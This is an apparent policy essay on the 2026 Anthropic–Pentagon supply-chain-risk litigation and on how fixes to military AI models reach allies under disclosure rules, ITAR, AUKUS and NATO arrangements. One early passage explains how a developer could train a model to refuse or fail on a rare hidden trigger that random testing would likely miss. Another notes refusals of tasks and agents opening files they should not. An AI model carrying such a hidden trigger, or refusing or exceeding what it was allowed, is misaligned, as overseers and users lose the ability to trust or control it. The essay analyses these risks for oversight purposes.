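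Anthropic denied that it could interfere, telling the D.C. Circuit that it had no visibility into deployed models, no technical control and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*. The government gradually gave up the claim that it could. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk in new versions. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

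New versions are a more serious worry. A developer could in principle train a model to refuse or fail in rare circumstances, and ordinary tests could easily miss it. If the hidden behaviour appeared in one prompt out of 100,000, a test of 2,995 randomly chosen prompts would have only about a 3 per cent chance of finding it. Testers would do better by trying situations the developer is known to dislike, such as requests about autonomous weapons, but they could still miss an unusual trigger.

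But that problem exists with every developer. Lin noted the government's concession that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the company differed only in having lost the Pentagon's trust. She added that the Pentagon did not dispute that it controlled when new models went into use. If it distrusted a new version, it could keep the old one, though it would also keep that version's faults.

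### Two courts and two laws

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March 2026 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She found that this definition is aimed at hidden attacks and does not describe a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

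The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. The law requires the Secretary to consider less intrusive measures, but Lin found no sign that anyone had done so. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company. The Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

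The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon may choose its contractors but argued that the Pentagon should have used its ordinary purchasing powers. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI during a war.

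On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why it does it.

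By then the government had abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, as *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

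Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the same judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had read the law's phrase "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so that it now "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*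 that the full court would probably hear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

If the ruling stands, it could discourage some safety fixes. A developer that finds its model unreliable at choosing targets might want to train the next version to refuse targeting requests. The Pentagon could call this a manipulation of the model's design, and the developer's good motives would not help it. A cautious company might then leave the model as it is and put a warning in the manual, which is a much weaker safeguard. But the majority was ruling on an open contract dispute, and it might take a different view of a fix that the Pentagon had tested and accepted.

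### Six months to change suppliers

On 5 March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. On 10 September about a tenth of the classified work still had to be moved, and Michael told reporters that he expected to finish by the end of the month. Maven's share had moved months earlier, according to Vincent. The Pentagon therefore missed its own deadline, although Lin's order of 26 March had suspended the designation on which the deadline was based, leaving only the other designation in force.

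The Pentagon may still be using some of Anthropic's technology. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a 20 November interview in which Michael was asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and also ruled out supply-chain work and the tasks that Anthropic refuses to support. His answer does not exclude other uses.

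Contractors bore part of the cost of the change. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members faced terminated contracts, disrupted work and the need to re-engineer products they sold to the government. One of Anthropic's partners, which had been paying it millions of dollars a year, switched to another model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if fully enforced, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The associations and Anthropic were arguing against the measures, which reached well beyond the Pentagon, so their accounts don't show what it cost to move the classified work alone.

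When the Pentagon changes models, its staff have to test the replacement on each task, rewrite system prompts that suited the old model, and retrain users who know the old model's weaknesses. Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok far faster. But he was defending his own decision, and a model's speed and popularity do not show how often it makes dangerous mistakes.

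Changing suppliers is sometimes the only fix left, for example if a developer refuses to correct a fault or goes out of business. But six months is too long to wait for an urgent fix. During that time the Pentagon still depended on Anthropic, which it had called a threat, because only Anthropic could have trained a corrected version of Claude. The Pentagon reportedly kept using the models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Amodei had offered to help with a transition, and Trump had threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help.

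Michael said that relying on a single model was a mistake, whatever one thinks of the dispute. A second model that has already passed its tests could take over within hours. But it also has to be tested and fixed separately, which adds work for an already understaffed test team.

### Who should have the last word?

The best argument for government control is that somebody has to answer to voters for how a country fights. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in the D.C. Circuit, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter an important technology is a risk even if the supplier means no harm. A developer that tightens a filter for good reasons may not know that a unit needs the blocked function that night. The military knows, but it can't always explain the need to a company.

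However, the officials who would have control are under orders to field new models within 30 days, and Hegseth has cut the office that checks weapons independently. They may also misjudge the technology. Lin concluded that the Pentagon's assessment of Anthropic rested on a "core misunderstanding" of how Claude worked, which the company could easily have corrected if asked.

Developers have the better claim to decide technical questions. They trained the model, they can see the same fault in other customers' copies, and they can often correct a filter before a government office can respond. If a developer reports that its model cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians, an official who disagrees should have test results to support that view. But a developer also has commercial interests, and it knows little about what happens on a classified network.

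The developer's control also lasts only while the company is hard to replace. At the February meeting, Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Once the Pentagon has moved its work to a less demanding supplier, the safeguard is gone and the first company has no influence left.

An independent arbiter could decide whether a fault is real, whether the proposed fix corrects it and what else the fix breaks. The military would still decide whether to accept the remaining risk in a particular operation. The arbiter would need experts with security clearances, access to the model and a deadline of perhaps two days. An arbiter would help most when each side suspects the other's motives, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did by March.

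Neither side has an obvious reason to want one, because each would give up some control. The experts would also be hard to find, and two days is too long in a battle. The existing candidates are weak. In March OpenAI said the Pentagon planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own officials, but described it as a forum for dialogue. The AI Futures Steering Committee has no staff of its own. Courts can settle disputes, but the D.C. Circuit took 206 days from the designation to its ruling, and it ruled on whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully, not on whether Claude was safe.

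The most workable approach is probably to base the rules on how much time there is. The developer could install an urgent filter after a short test and notify a named officer, who could immediately switch back to the previous version. The officer would have to sign for the risk of doing so, and permission to use the previous version would expire after a few days unless the arbiter agreed to extend it. Retrained models would still go through the Pentagon's own tests and approval. This would let the military make the final decision during an operation without letting it quietly remove a safeguard permanently.

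### When a developer pauses for safety

A developer may also withdraw a feature from all users because it no longer considers the feature safe. In September 2026 OpenAI paused tool use for its most capable models. Tool use lets a model act through other software, such as by searching files or running programs. Without it, a model can still answer questions but cannot do most of an agent's work.

A fixed copy would keep running through such a pause. The military would lose nothing immediately, but it would still face whatever danger had alarmed the developer. It would be safer only if the developer explained the problem and an official ordered users to stop using the tools. A company busy with its own incident may not think of its defence customers first, particularly if it can't see how they use the model.

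A developer that runs the service could switch off the tools for the military and everyone else at once. This would protect users from the fault but interrupt their work without warning. An analyst whose agent sorts incoming drone reports would have to sort them by hand, and allied staff on the same service would lose the tools too.

OpenAI's February agreement does not settle whether a pause of this kind applies to defence users. The published text does not exempt them, give OpenAI an express right to suspend the service for safety reasons, or require it to give the Pentagon notice. The answer would also depend on which version the Pentagon was running, since an older model might not count among the "most capable", and on whether it used tools.

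Under Trump's memorandum NSPM-11, by contrast, a developer bound by the rule on mission-critical systems might need federal approval before pausing an agent on a military network. Requiring approval makes sense for a system that helps defend a base under attack, but if an agent has begun to open files it should not touch, the harm grows while the developer waits for an answer. The contract could let the developer immediately pause tools used for routine work and require approval only for a short list of tasks the Pentagon has named in advance. Units doing those tasks would need a second model or a manual procedure ready, since a pause might be the right decision for them as well.

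## How does a fix reach allied forces?

Suppose the US Army has retrained the ambulance software and American officials have approved the new version. The Royal Air Force (RAF) flies the same drones with the same fault, and it has a detachment working in Norway in January. The American programme office could send the RAF three things: the new model weights, its test results, and a plain warning not to rely on the labels in snow.

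### What the Americans may disclose

A fix first goes through a foreign disclosure check. Under the US National Disclosure Policy, only officials with delegated authority may release classified military information to another government. They must judge, among other things, whether the release serves American military and foreign policy aims and whether the recipient will protect the information as well as the United States does. They should also release no more than the recipient needs. Programmes that deal with an ally regularly usually have a written delegation that lists what their staff may release without asking anyone more senior. The check can be quick if the delegation for these drones includes software updates, but if it covers only the version that the RAF bought, somebody has to ask for permission to send the next one.

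The weights are the hardest to release, because a model can retain traces of its training data. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a model developed with classified data must be classified at least as highly as that data. It may need a higher classification, because many small secrets can reveal more together than separately. If the Americans apply the same principle, a few hours of secret video among the winter images would make the whole model secret. If some of the video came from a third country, they would normally also need that country's consent to release the model.

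An enemy could use a table of errors by camera angle, altitude and snow depth to work out when a military truck will pass for an ambulance. An overall test score would give away little, so the programme office could release a summary and hold back the table. The RAF would then struggle to judge whether the results apply to its own missions.

A warning to allies can leave out the secret details. Intelligence agencies often print a releasable version of a secret report below a "tear line", and a programme office could do the same with a fault report. But a cautious official might remove so much that the warning becomes as vague as the Patriot message about "very long run times". A warning such as "Do not rely on vehicle labels when there is any snow on the ground" is specific enough for a crew to follow and reveals nothing about how the model works.

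### Export licences for software and data

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, control exports of American military equipment, software and technical data. Technical data is the information needed to design, make, operate, test, repair or modify the equipment. Emailing technical data abroad is an export, and so is showing it to a British officer in Florida. The ITAR also control defence services, such as an American engineer's help with a foreign weapon.

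The rules predate machine learning, and lawyers disagree about how to classify a trained model under them. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* treats it as an open question whether weights, training data and simulation environments are technical data or defence services. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute, notes that export controls may apply to models, algorithms and training data. Weights made for a military drone would probably need a licence or an exemption whichever category they fall into, since the ITAR also control military software. Detailed test results are probably technical data. But the definition of technical data excludes general descriptions of a system, so a warning without technical detail probably needs no licence, though instructions for adjusting the camera might.

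Commercial chatbots usually come under the Commerce Department's separate export rules. In January 2025 the department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO. The department does not enforce the rule, but the law firm Pillsbury points out that it is still legally in effect. If allied staff use a chatbot on the developer's servers, the developer can correct it for them without exporting any weights.

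### The sales case that pays for support

An ally can buy American equipment from the manufacturer, under an export licence, or from the US government, through the Foreign Military Sales programme. In a government sale, the Pentagon obtains the equipment and support for it, and supplies both to the ally under a signed letter of offer and acceptance. Officials call this arrangement a case. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) do not require a separate licence for what the letter authorises, although the disclosure decision still applies.

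The ally pays the cost of the support plus an administrative charge. If the RAF's case includes software support, the programme office can bill the RAF's share of the fix to that case. If the RAF bought only the drones and some spare parts, the two governments have to amend the case or write a new one, which commonly takes months. Even if engineers build the fix in a few weeks, this paperwork could take longer than testing.

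A single system may depend on both kinds of sale. Manufacturers told the State Department that in some systems the only classified part is software, which the US government supplies to the foreign government for installation after the hardware is exported (Federal Register, 2024). Fixes to that software go through the US government and fixes to the rest of the system go through the manufacturer, so if a fix changes both, the ally has to wait for the slower of the two.

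The US Air Force already has a routine way to send urgent aircraft fixes abroad. It issues "time compliance technical orders", which describe a modification and set a date for completing it. The most urgent ones ground an aircraft until technicians have done the work. Foreign customers receive the orders for their aircraft through their sales cases and decide for themselves whether to comply. A similar order could be used to deliver new weights for an AI model.

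### The AUKUS exemption

Britain and Australia have an advantage over other allies through AUKUS, their security partnership with the United States. Since September 2024, many military exports among the three countries have needed no ITAR licence. The conditions stand in the federal code (eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*):

- Each party is an American company registered with the State Department, a national government body of one of the three countries, or a British or Australian organisation on a list of Authorized Users.
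- The transfer stays within the territory of the three countries.
- The item is not on the Excluded Technology List.
- The value is below the level at which the State Department must notify Congress, and the transfer does not involve making significant military equipment abroad.

By December 2025, when the US Department of State published the final rule in its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), more than 700 British and Australian organisations had become Authorized Users. If the RAF bought the drones commercially, the manufacturer could therefore send the new weights to a base in England as soon as the disclosure decision allowed it. The exemption removes only the licence requirement, so other rules still apply, such as those on handling classified material and the National Security Agency's requirements for encryption equipment.

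The detachment in Norway is outside the three countries. The final rule added a second exemption for on-site support of the three armed forces, which lets eligible parties pass equipment and software on to those forces after the original export. The manufacturer could send the weights to England, and the RAF could forward them to the detachment. But this exemption does not mention defence services, so an American engineer who advised the detachment on installing the weights would seem to need some other authority.

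The excluded list matters more for AI than its title suggests. In the copy published as CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126*, it includes:

- most items under missile technology controls, which can include long-range drones
- anti-tamper features that are not yet installed in the equipment they protect
- classified electronic countermeasures and classified encryption equipment
- everything in Category XXI, which catches military items that fit no other category, unless the State Department specifically allows it

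Software that only labels vehicles may fall outside the list. But if the new version adds a feature to stop an enemy copying the weights from a captured drone, that feature could count as anti-tamper technology that is not yet installed, because it arrives separately. A new kind of AI could also fall under Category XXI because no other category covers it. The State Department did make one useful cut to the list, dropping two entries on source code after companies argued that engineers need the code for joint development and integration.

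Over three months, the US Department of State found that the list would have applied to about 18 per cent of licence requests for Australia and the UK. It processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days, within the legal limits of 30 days for work under government agreements and 45 days for the rest. If the RAF's drones mislabelled four ambulances a day, as in the earlier example, a 16.6-day wait would mean about 66 more wrong labels unless the RAF banned them.

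American engineers may need a licence to help an ally even when no American data crosses a border. A commenter described an Australian defence department hiring a US company to advise on classified electronic equipment, using only Australian information. The State Department answered that classified services for such equipment remain excluded, but that a service isn't classified merely because the engineers look at classified information. An American developer should therefore check whether it needs a licence before helping an ally repair its own model.

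The exemption also covers only the three partners. If the RAF wanted to pass the corrected software to the Norwegian air force, it would need American permission. One commenter proposed letting the countries involved authorise such transfers to NATO members and other close allies themselves, but the State Department declined. American rules on passing software on also apply to software that British engineers write using American technical data received under the exemption. Companies asked for similar changes to Foreign Military Sales, arguing that AUKUS needs those changes to succeed, but the department treated this as outside the scope of the rule.

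### What to send first

| | New model weights | Test results | Plain warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign disclosure | Full review, at the classification of the training data | Review, easier for a summary than for details | Short review if the text leaves out secret details |
| Export control | Licence, exemption or sales case | Usually the same, as technical data | Probably none |
| Payment | A sales case or support contract | Little, if the tests are already done | None |
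| Work on arrival | Tests, approval and installation on every drone | Reading by specialists | An order from a commander |

The warning can move fastest. An American liaison officer could telephone the RAF the same day, and a British commander could ban use of the labels in snow that evening. The test results should go next, because British specialists can read them and prepare their own tests while the weights are being cleared. Sending everything in one package would delay the warning until the slowest part was ready.

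### What Britain does with a fix

The British rules are in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI. Each of the ministry's major organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must make sure its AI projects have proper assurance. All had appointed one by 2025, according to the UK Defence Journal. When a system moves from one organisation to another, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk.

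JSP 936 sets stricter rules for using foreign AI than for sharing British AI. Before the UK uses AI developed elsewhere, the responsible officer "must" be satisfied, directly or through delegates, that it meets British policy, and there has to be a statement of ethical assurance. When Britain shares its own AI, the officer "should" check as far as possible that the partner will use it in line with that policy. JSP 936 doesn't specify whether a retrained version of a foreign model needs a new statement, but it calls for a fresh ethical risk assessment when a material change affects the overall risk.

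The RAF would also have to test the new version, because JSP 936 requires regression testing after an update as well as tests of the new behaviour. If the Americans tested the software on a different computer or with a different camera, the British must analyse the difference. They also need to know the model's assumptions, known errors and intended conditions of use before they reuse it, so the weights would be of little use to them without the test results.

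The British rules let a programme argue that a new AI system poses no more risk than whatever it replaces. This standard is harder for a fix to meet than it looks, because a system in service that behaves outside acceptable bounds must come out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Once the RAF has banned the labels, the fair comparison is with analysts working without them, and the retrained software has to do better than they do.

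A system's level of ethical risk determines how senior the final decision-maker is. The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or in exceptional cases a minister, approves systems with severe or critical risks. Joint committees consider systems with major risks, and the organisation itself handles those with lower risks. JSP 936 sets no deadline for any of these steps, and its cover note describes the requirements as an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

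Before buying military AI, officials should check whether foreign export controls on data, algorithms and models would allow their ministry to maintain, modify and upgrade it. Otherwise, they may discover a restriction only when they need an urgent fix.

### Australia's Accountable Officers

Australia has also published rules. The Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires one identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, to answer for a system in its present state at every stage of its life. When the system changes hands, for example from the buyers to the users, the department must document the transfer. Before the transfer, the outgoing officer must record and accept the system's risks and limits and tell the successor about them.

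The same policy requires testing, reviews after incidents and a clear chain of custody. If an American fix reached Australia, the records should show who held it and who had accepted its remaining faults. But the policy has no separate procedure for updates from an ally and no time limit for installing them. It does not apply to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, which has its own framework.

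An American programme office therefore has to find a Responsible AI Senior Officer in London and an Accountable Officer in Canberra. Their duties differ from each other's and from those of an American authorising official. Goussac and Boulanin observe that states are each adapting how they buy military AI, without shared learning or common vocabularies. For an urgent fix, a current list of these officials' names and telephone numbers would help more than a common vocabulary and be much easier to agree on.

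### NATO's review board, its standards and its own Maven

NATO created its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 to help allies put its principles for responsible AI into practice. The board aimed to finish a certification standard by the end of 2023, but in November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence still described the board as developing it, along with guidance on managing risk. The board advises allies but cannot approve a fix for a national system or order anyone to install one.

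NATO's standardisation agreements are a more practical tool. Allies agree on a common specification, and each then decides whether to adopt it and with what reservations. STANAG 4609, for example, sets a format for motion imagery, including drone video, so that one country's software can read another's recordings. A similar agreement for AI fixes could specify how to label a model's version, list its known faults and report its test results. Allies would still have to decide for themselves what to disclose, but their engineers wouldn't have to work out a new file format during an emergency.

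NATO also operates AI itself. In March 2025 its communications agency signed a contract with Palantir for a NATO version of the Maven Smart System, for use by Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. The purchase took six months from the statement of requirements, which is very fast for NATO. The alliance did not publish the price.

This makes NATO a customer with its own copy to fix. A correction to the American Maven does not automatically change the NATO version, which runs under a different contract and needs NATO's own security approval. Palantir could in principle prepare one correction for both. NATO's published material is unclear on whether the contract requires this, or whether the Pentagon would have to agree first if the correction came from American military data.

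### Why the EU AI Act does not help

Most European allies belong to the European Union, whose AI Act has detailed rules on monitoring high-risk systems after sale and correcting their faults. Article 2(3) exempts systems used exclusively for military or security purposes from these rules and from the duty to report incidents, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. The exemption also applies if the system stays outside the EU and only its output is used in the EU for those purposes.

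The EU's governments had legal reasons for this. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The act's preamble adds that the law of war is a more suitable framework for AI in military operations. But that law mostly governs how forces use a system, and it does not require a supplier to send a corrected version to every customer within a certain time.

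Because of the word "exclusively", the act still covers some systems that armies use. If a company sells one vehicle-recognition program to both armies and road authorities, the civilian product has to comply. A fault found in traffic cameras could then lead to a correction that the army also receives, if it uses the same version and its contract includes updates. If the ambulance software exists only for military drones, there is no civilian version whose faults could prompt a fix.

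### Laboratories and engineers that allies share

Australia, Canada and the UK already run a joint laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Its staff prepare the F-35 fighter's "mission data", the files that help its sensors recognise radars and other threats. When an enemy changes its radar, the staff can revise these files without rewriting the aircraft's main software. As with a fix to the ambulance labels, specialists gather new examples, change how the system recognises things, and test the result before releasing it.

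The three governments pay for the laboratory jointly, but it does not appear to publish each country's share or its usual turnaround time. The separate laboratory that serves American F-35s offers a rough guide to turnaround. The Pentagon's operational test office reported that an urgent reprogramming exercise there in 2016 took about twice as many working hours as the US Air Force's standard allows. Even a specialist laboratory may therefore be slow while its tools are immature.

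A joint laboratory for AI fixes could hold winter images from all its members and retrain one model for all of them to use. Its staff would already have clearances and know one another, which matters when a fix is urgent. They would still need permission to use American data, even on an American base. Each government would also have to accept that its partners could see its images, or at least a model trained on them.

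Foreign governments that operate the Patriot air-defence system can share engineering support by paying into two programmes through Foreign Military Sales. The International Engineering Services Program maintains and improves the system, and the Field Surveillance Program checks how its missiles age. In February 2022 the Pentagon told Congress that support for Taiwan, including its participation in both programmes, would cost an estimated $100 million over five years.

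The engineers are already under contract when a fault appears, so nobody has to negotiate a new case first. Sharing also spreads the fixed costs. If a retraining costs $6 million and six air forces need it, each pays $1 million, and a small air force gets a fix it could not have afforded alone. But the members have to agree on priorities. A country that flies its drones only in the desert has little reason to pay a sixth of the price of a fix for snow, unless it expects the others to help pay for a sandstorm fix later.

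### Do allies accept one another's tests?

Military aviation has a working system for relying on another country's safety approvals. A national airworthiness authority decides whether a military aircraft is safe to fly and whether the organisations that design and repair it are competent. When one authority wants to rely on another, it first studies the other's laws, staff and procedures, usually through a long questionnaire and sometimes a visit. It then signs a recognition that lists what it will accept, such as repairs or design approvals. European authorities do this through a common process under the European Defence Agency, and Australia recognises several foreign authorities. The receiving authority remains responsible for its own aircraft, but it can use the other's evidence without repeating every test.

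No comparable arrangement for military AI appears to be in force. JSP 936 lets the British use foreign evidence but requires them to make their own judgement. There is a good technical reason for this caution. A model that recognises ambulances in Texas may fail among snow-covered pines in Norway, where a wing tested in Texas would very probably still hold its load. An agreement to recognise allies' AI testing would have to specify the conditions and hardware as well as the testers' competence.

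Even limited recognition could save a lot of time. Suppose the Americans have tested the retrained software on the eight groups of cases in the earlier example, with 299 scenes in each, and the RAF wants to add two groups for ambulances and trucks in the low light of an Arctic winter. If the RAF accepts the American results, it needs 598 new scenes instead of 2,990 for all ten groups. At 20 scenes a day, filming would take about 30 days instead of 150.

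The RAF could also start testing before the weights arrive by sending its Norwegian scenes to the American test team, which would run the new version on them and return only the scores. Britain would have to clear the images for release, but the United States would not have to release the model. If the scores were poor, the developer could retrain the software again before either country installed it.

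## What happens when allies disagree about a fix or depend on another state for it?

An ally may receive a fix and decide not to install it. Suppose the RAF tests the retrained ambulance software and finds that it works in snow but makes more mistakes than the old version in the low light of an Arctic winter. The RAF could reasonably keep the old version, along with its ban on using the labels in snow. The US Army, which in this example flies mostly by day, could also reasonably install the new one. The two forces would then fly the same drones with different software, perhaps all winter, while sharing what the drones find.

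### A wrong label from an ally

An RAF drone in Norway films a snow-covered ambulance. The old software labels it "military truck" and sends the label and position to a map that both forces use. The British crew ignores the label, as ordered, but nobody has told the drone to stop sending it. An American analyst sees a military truck on the map and adds it to a list of possible targets. The two forces had several safeguards, and all of them missed the label:

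| Safeguard | Why it missed the label |
|---|---|
| American retraining | It corrected the American copies, which do not re-examine labels that arrive from outside |
| American regression tests | They covered what the new version does with video, not what analysts do with an ally's labels |
| Second confirmation | The Americans dropped it once all their own drones had the new version |
| American version records | They correctly show every American drone as up to date |
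| British ban | It stops British crews relying on the labels but does not stop the drones sending them |

A partial fix can even make things worse. In the earlier example, drones film 40 ambulances a day in snow and label four of them wrongly. Suppose British drones film a quarter of the ambulances. While everyone has the old version, a second person catches nine of every ten wrong labels, so 0.4 a day get through. If the Americans then fix their own drones and drop the second check, the British drones still produce one wrong label a day and nobody catches it, so the number getting through rises from 0.4 to one a day.

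The same label could also reach the analyst twice, once directly and once through NATO's version of Maven, and look like two separate sightings.

The Americans could prevent this even if the RAF never installed the new version. Each label would have to include the software version that produced it and the conditions at the time. The American software could then check a list of known faults and display any label that the old version produced in snow as "vehicle, type unconfirmed". An analyst would have to look at the video before treating the vehicle as a truck.

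A national caveat might also stop a strike based on the label. Britain could forbid strikes on vehicles that only an RAF drone had identified in snow, unless a British officer had checked the video. Coalitions often rely on a national representative at headquarters to enforce such limits. At the pace of the Iran campaign, about 340 targets a day, one representative working around the clock would have about four minutes for each target. The caveat would work better if it were attached to the label.

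In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose that each country register its autonomous systems and the state of their models. A digital contract between the national systems would record each country's caveats, and software on both sides would enforce it. The system would also reject targeting data whose origin or integrity it could not verify. That check alone would not stop the ambulance label, which came unaltered from a British drone, so the system would also need the list of known faults. The proposal has not been tested in the field, and the paper lists empirical validation as an open question.

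### Britain's demand for the F-35 software

An ally may also be unable to get a fix it wants because another state controls the updates. Governments have argued about this for two decades over the F-35, an American stealth fighter. Britain contributed $2 billion to its development and wanted the source code, which programmers need to change the software. In 2005 the House of Commons Defence Committee questioned whether Britain should stay in the programme if it could not maintain and upgrade the aircraft independently, according to Moore, Young and colleagues (2010), in *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements*.

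In March 2006 Paul Drayson, the British minister for defence procurement, went to Washington and threatened to cancel a $21 billion order for 150 aircraft. The Washington Times (2006) reported that without full access to the software, the jets could be "switched off" without warning. FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum* reported that British and Australian officials told Congress they would not sign the next agreement without guaranteed access to the technology they needed to operate and sustain their aircraft.

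President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced in May 2006 that Britain would be able to "successfully operate, upgrade, employ and maintain" its Joint Strike Fighters and would keep "operational sovereignty" over them. Britain particularly wanted to be able to make urgent upgrades based on operating experience, according to FlightGlobal. A safety fix would often be an upgrade of this kind. The two governments did not settle the details until December, when Lord Drayson signed a memorandum with Gordon England, the US deputy defense secretary. Drayson said he had received "the necessary assurances from the US on technology transfer" (*Lord Drayson signs joint strike fighter deal* (2006)).

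Three years later the Americans announced that they would not give the source code to anyone, including Britain. One facility would make all the changes and send new software to all the aircraft's operators. The British ministry replied that it had the data it needed at that stage and was confident it would get the rest. Moore and colleagues saw this as reopening a dispute the two leaders had supposedly settled. But "operational sovereignty" is vague enough that both governments could claim to have kept the promise.

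According to TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, Israel is the only F-35 operator known to have the right to install its own software, work outside the American network that handles updates and mission data, and do the heaviest maintenance itself. It still needs spare parts from abroad. Other countries pay the full cost of a US Air Force centre that programs and tests their mission data, and American policy does not let them run independent tests outside the continental United States. A similar rule for the ambulance software would stop the RAF from testing it independently in Norway.

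### The "kill switch"

In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine, and European newspapers asked whether Washington could remotely disable the F-35s it had sold to allies. The Belgian chief of defence said he had no indication that this was possible, and the Swiss defence department said that nobody could block the jets from outside. Lockheed Martin, which builds the jets, pointed to these denials and said it delivers "all system infrastructure and data required" for customers to sustain their aircraft, according to Fortune (2025). The Pentagon's F-35 office said "There is no kill switch" and promised all users full functionality and support, in a statement quoted in Breaking Defense's *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’* (2025).

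No public evidence shows that the denials are false, but they address only a narrow question. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Breaking Defense that F-35s without American updates could still fly but would be much more likely to be shot down. Without American maintainers and parts, they would not fly for long. A partner can also be expelled from the programme. In 2019 the United States, with support from other partners, expelled Turkey for buying Russian air-defence missiles and refused to deliver jets Turkey had already paid for.

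The Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, suggested another option in February 2026: "jailbreaking" the F-35 like an iPhone, meaning loading software without the supplier's permission. He gave no details. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, points out that this would not replace American parts and mission data, and could prompt Washington to cut off any remaining support. The same month, Lord Coaker, a British defence minister, answered a question in Parliament about the kill switch. He said that Britain had operational sovereignty and could fly its F-35s at a time and place of its choosing, but did not mention who writes the updates (Parallel Parliament's *F-35 Aircraft* (2026)).

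There appears to be no public case of Washington withholding an F-35 safety fix to pressure a partner. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because a political delay looks much like a slow disclosure review from outside.

AI that runs on a supplier's servers is more exposed than a fighter jet, because the supplier can switch it off. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, a paper prompted by Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Wei and Shu (2026) add that the supplier can also narrow, delay or reprice access. They argue that this possibility alone gives the supplier bargaining power once a force has built its work around one model.

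### A fix without a reason

A government may also send a fix but keep the reason for it secret. The framework for testing frontier models that President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026 shows how little allies may learn. Companies can choose to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". Agencies use a classified process to test how good the models are at cyber attacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026).

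The administration finished the framework in August and discussed it with industry. It planned to share the details only with participating companies, leaving out American allies, researchers and other firms (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). It was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and the UK did not respond to Axios. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*, 2026). By then a coalition of groups from the left and right had called for its release (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026).

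A columnist at Semafor agreed that the secrecy does not inspire confidence, since governments do not test cars or approve medicines in secret. But he thought the framework was mainly meant to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a fair reason to keep test results secret, but a less convincing one for withholding the rules of the process, which an ally could read without learning how to attack anything.

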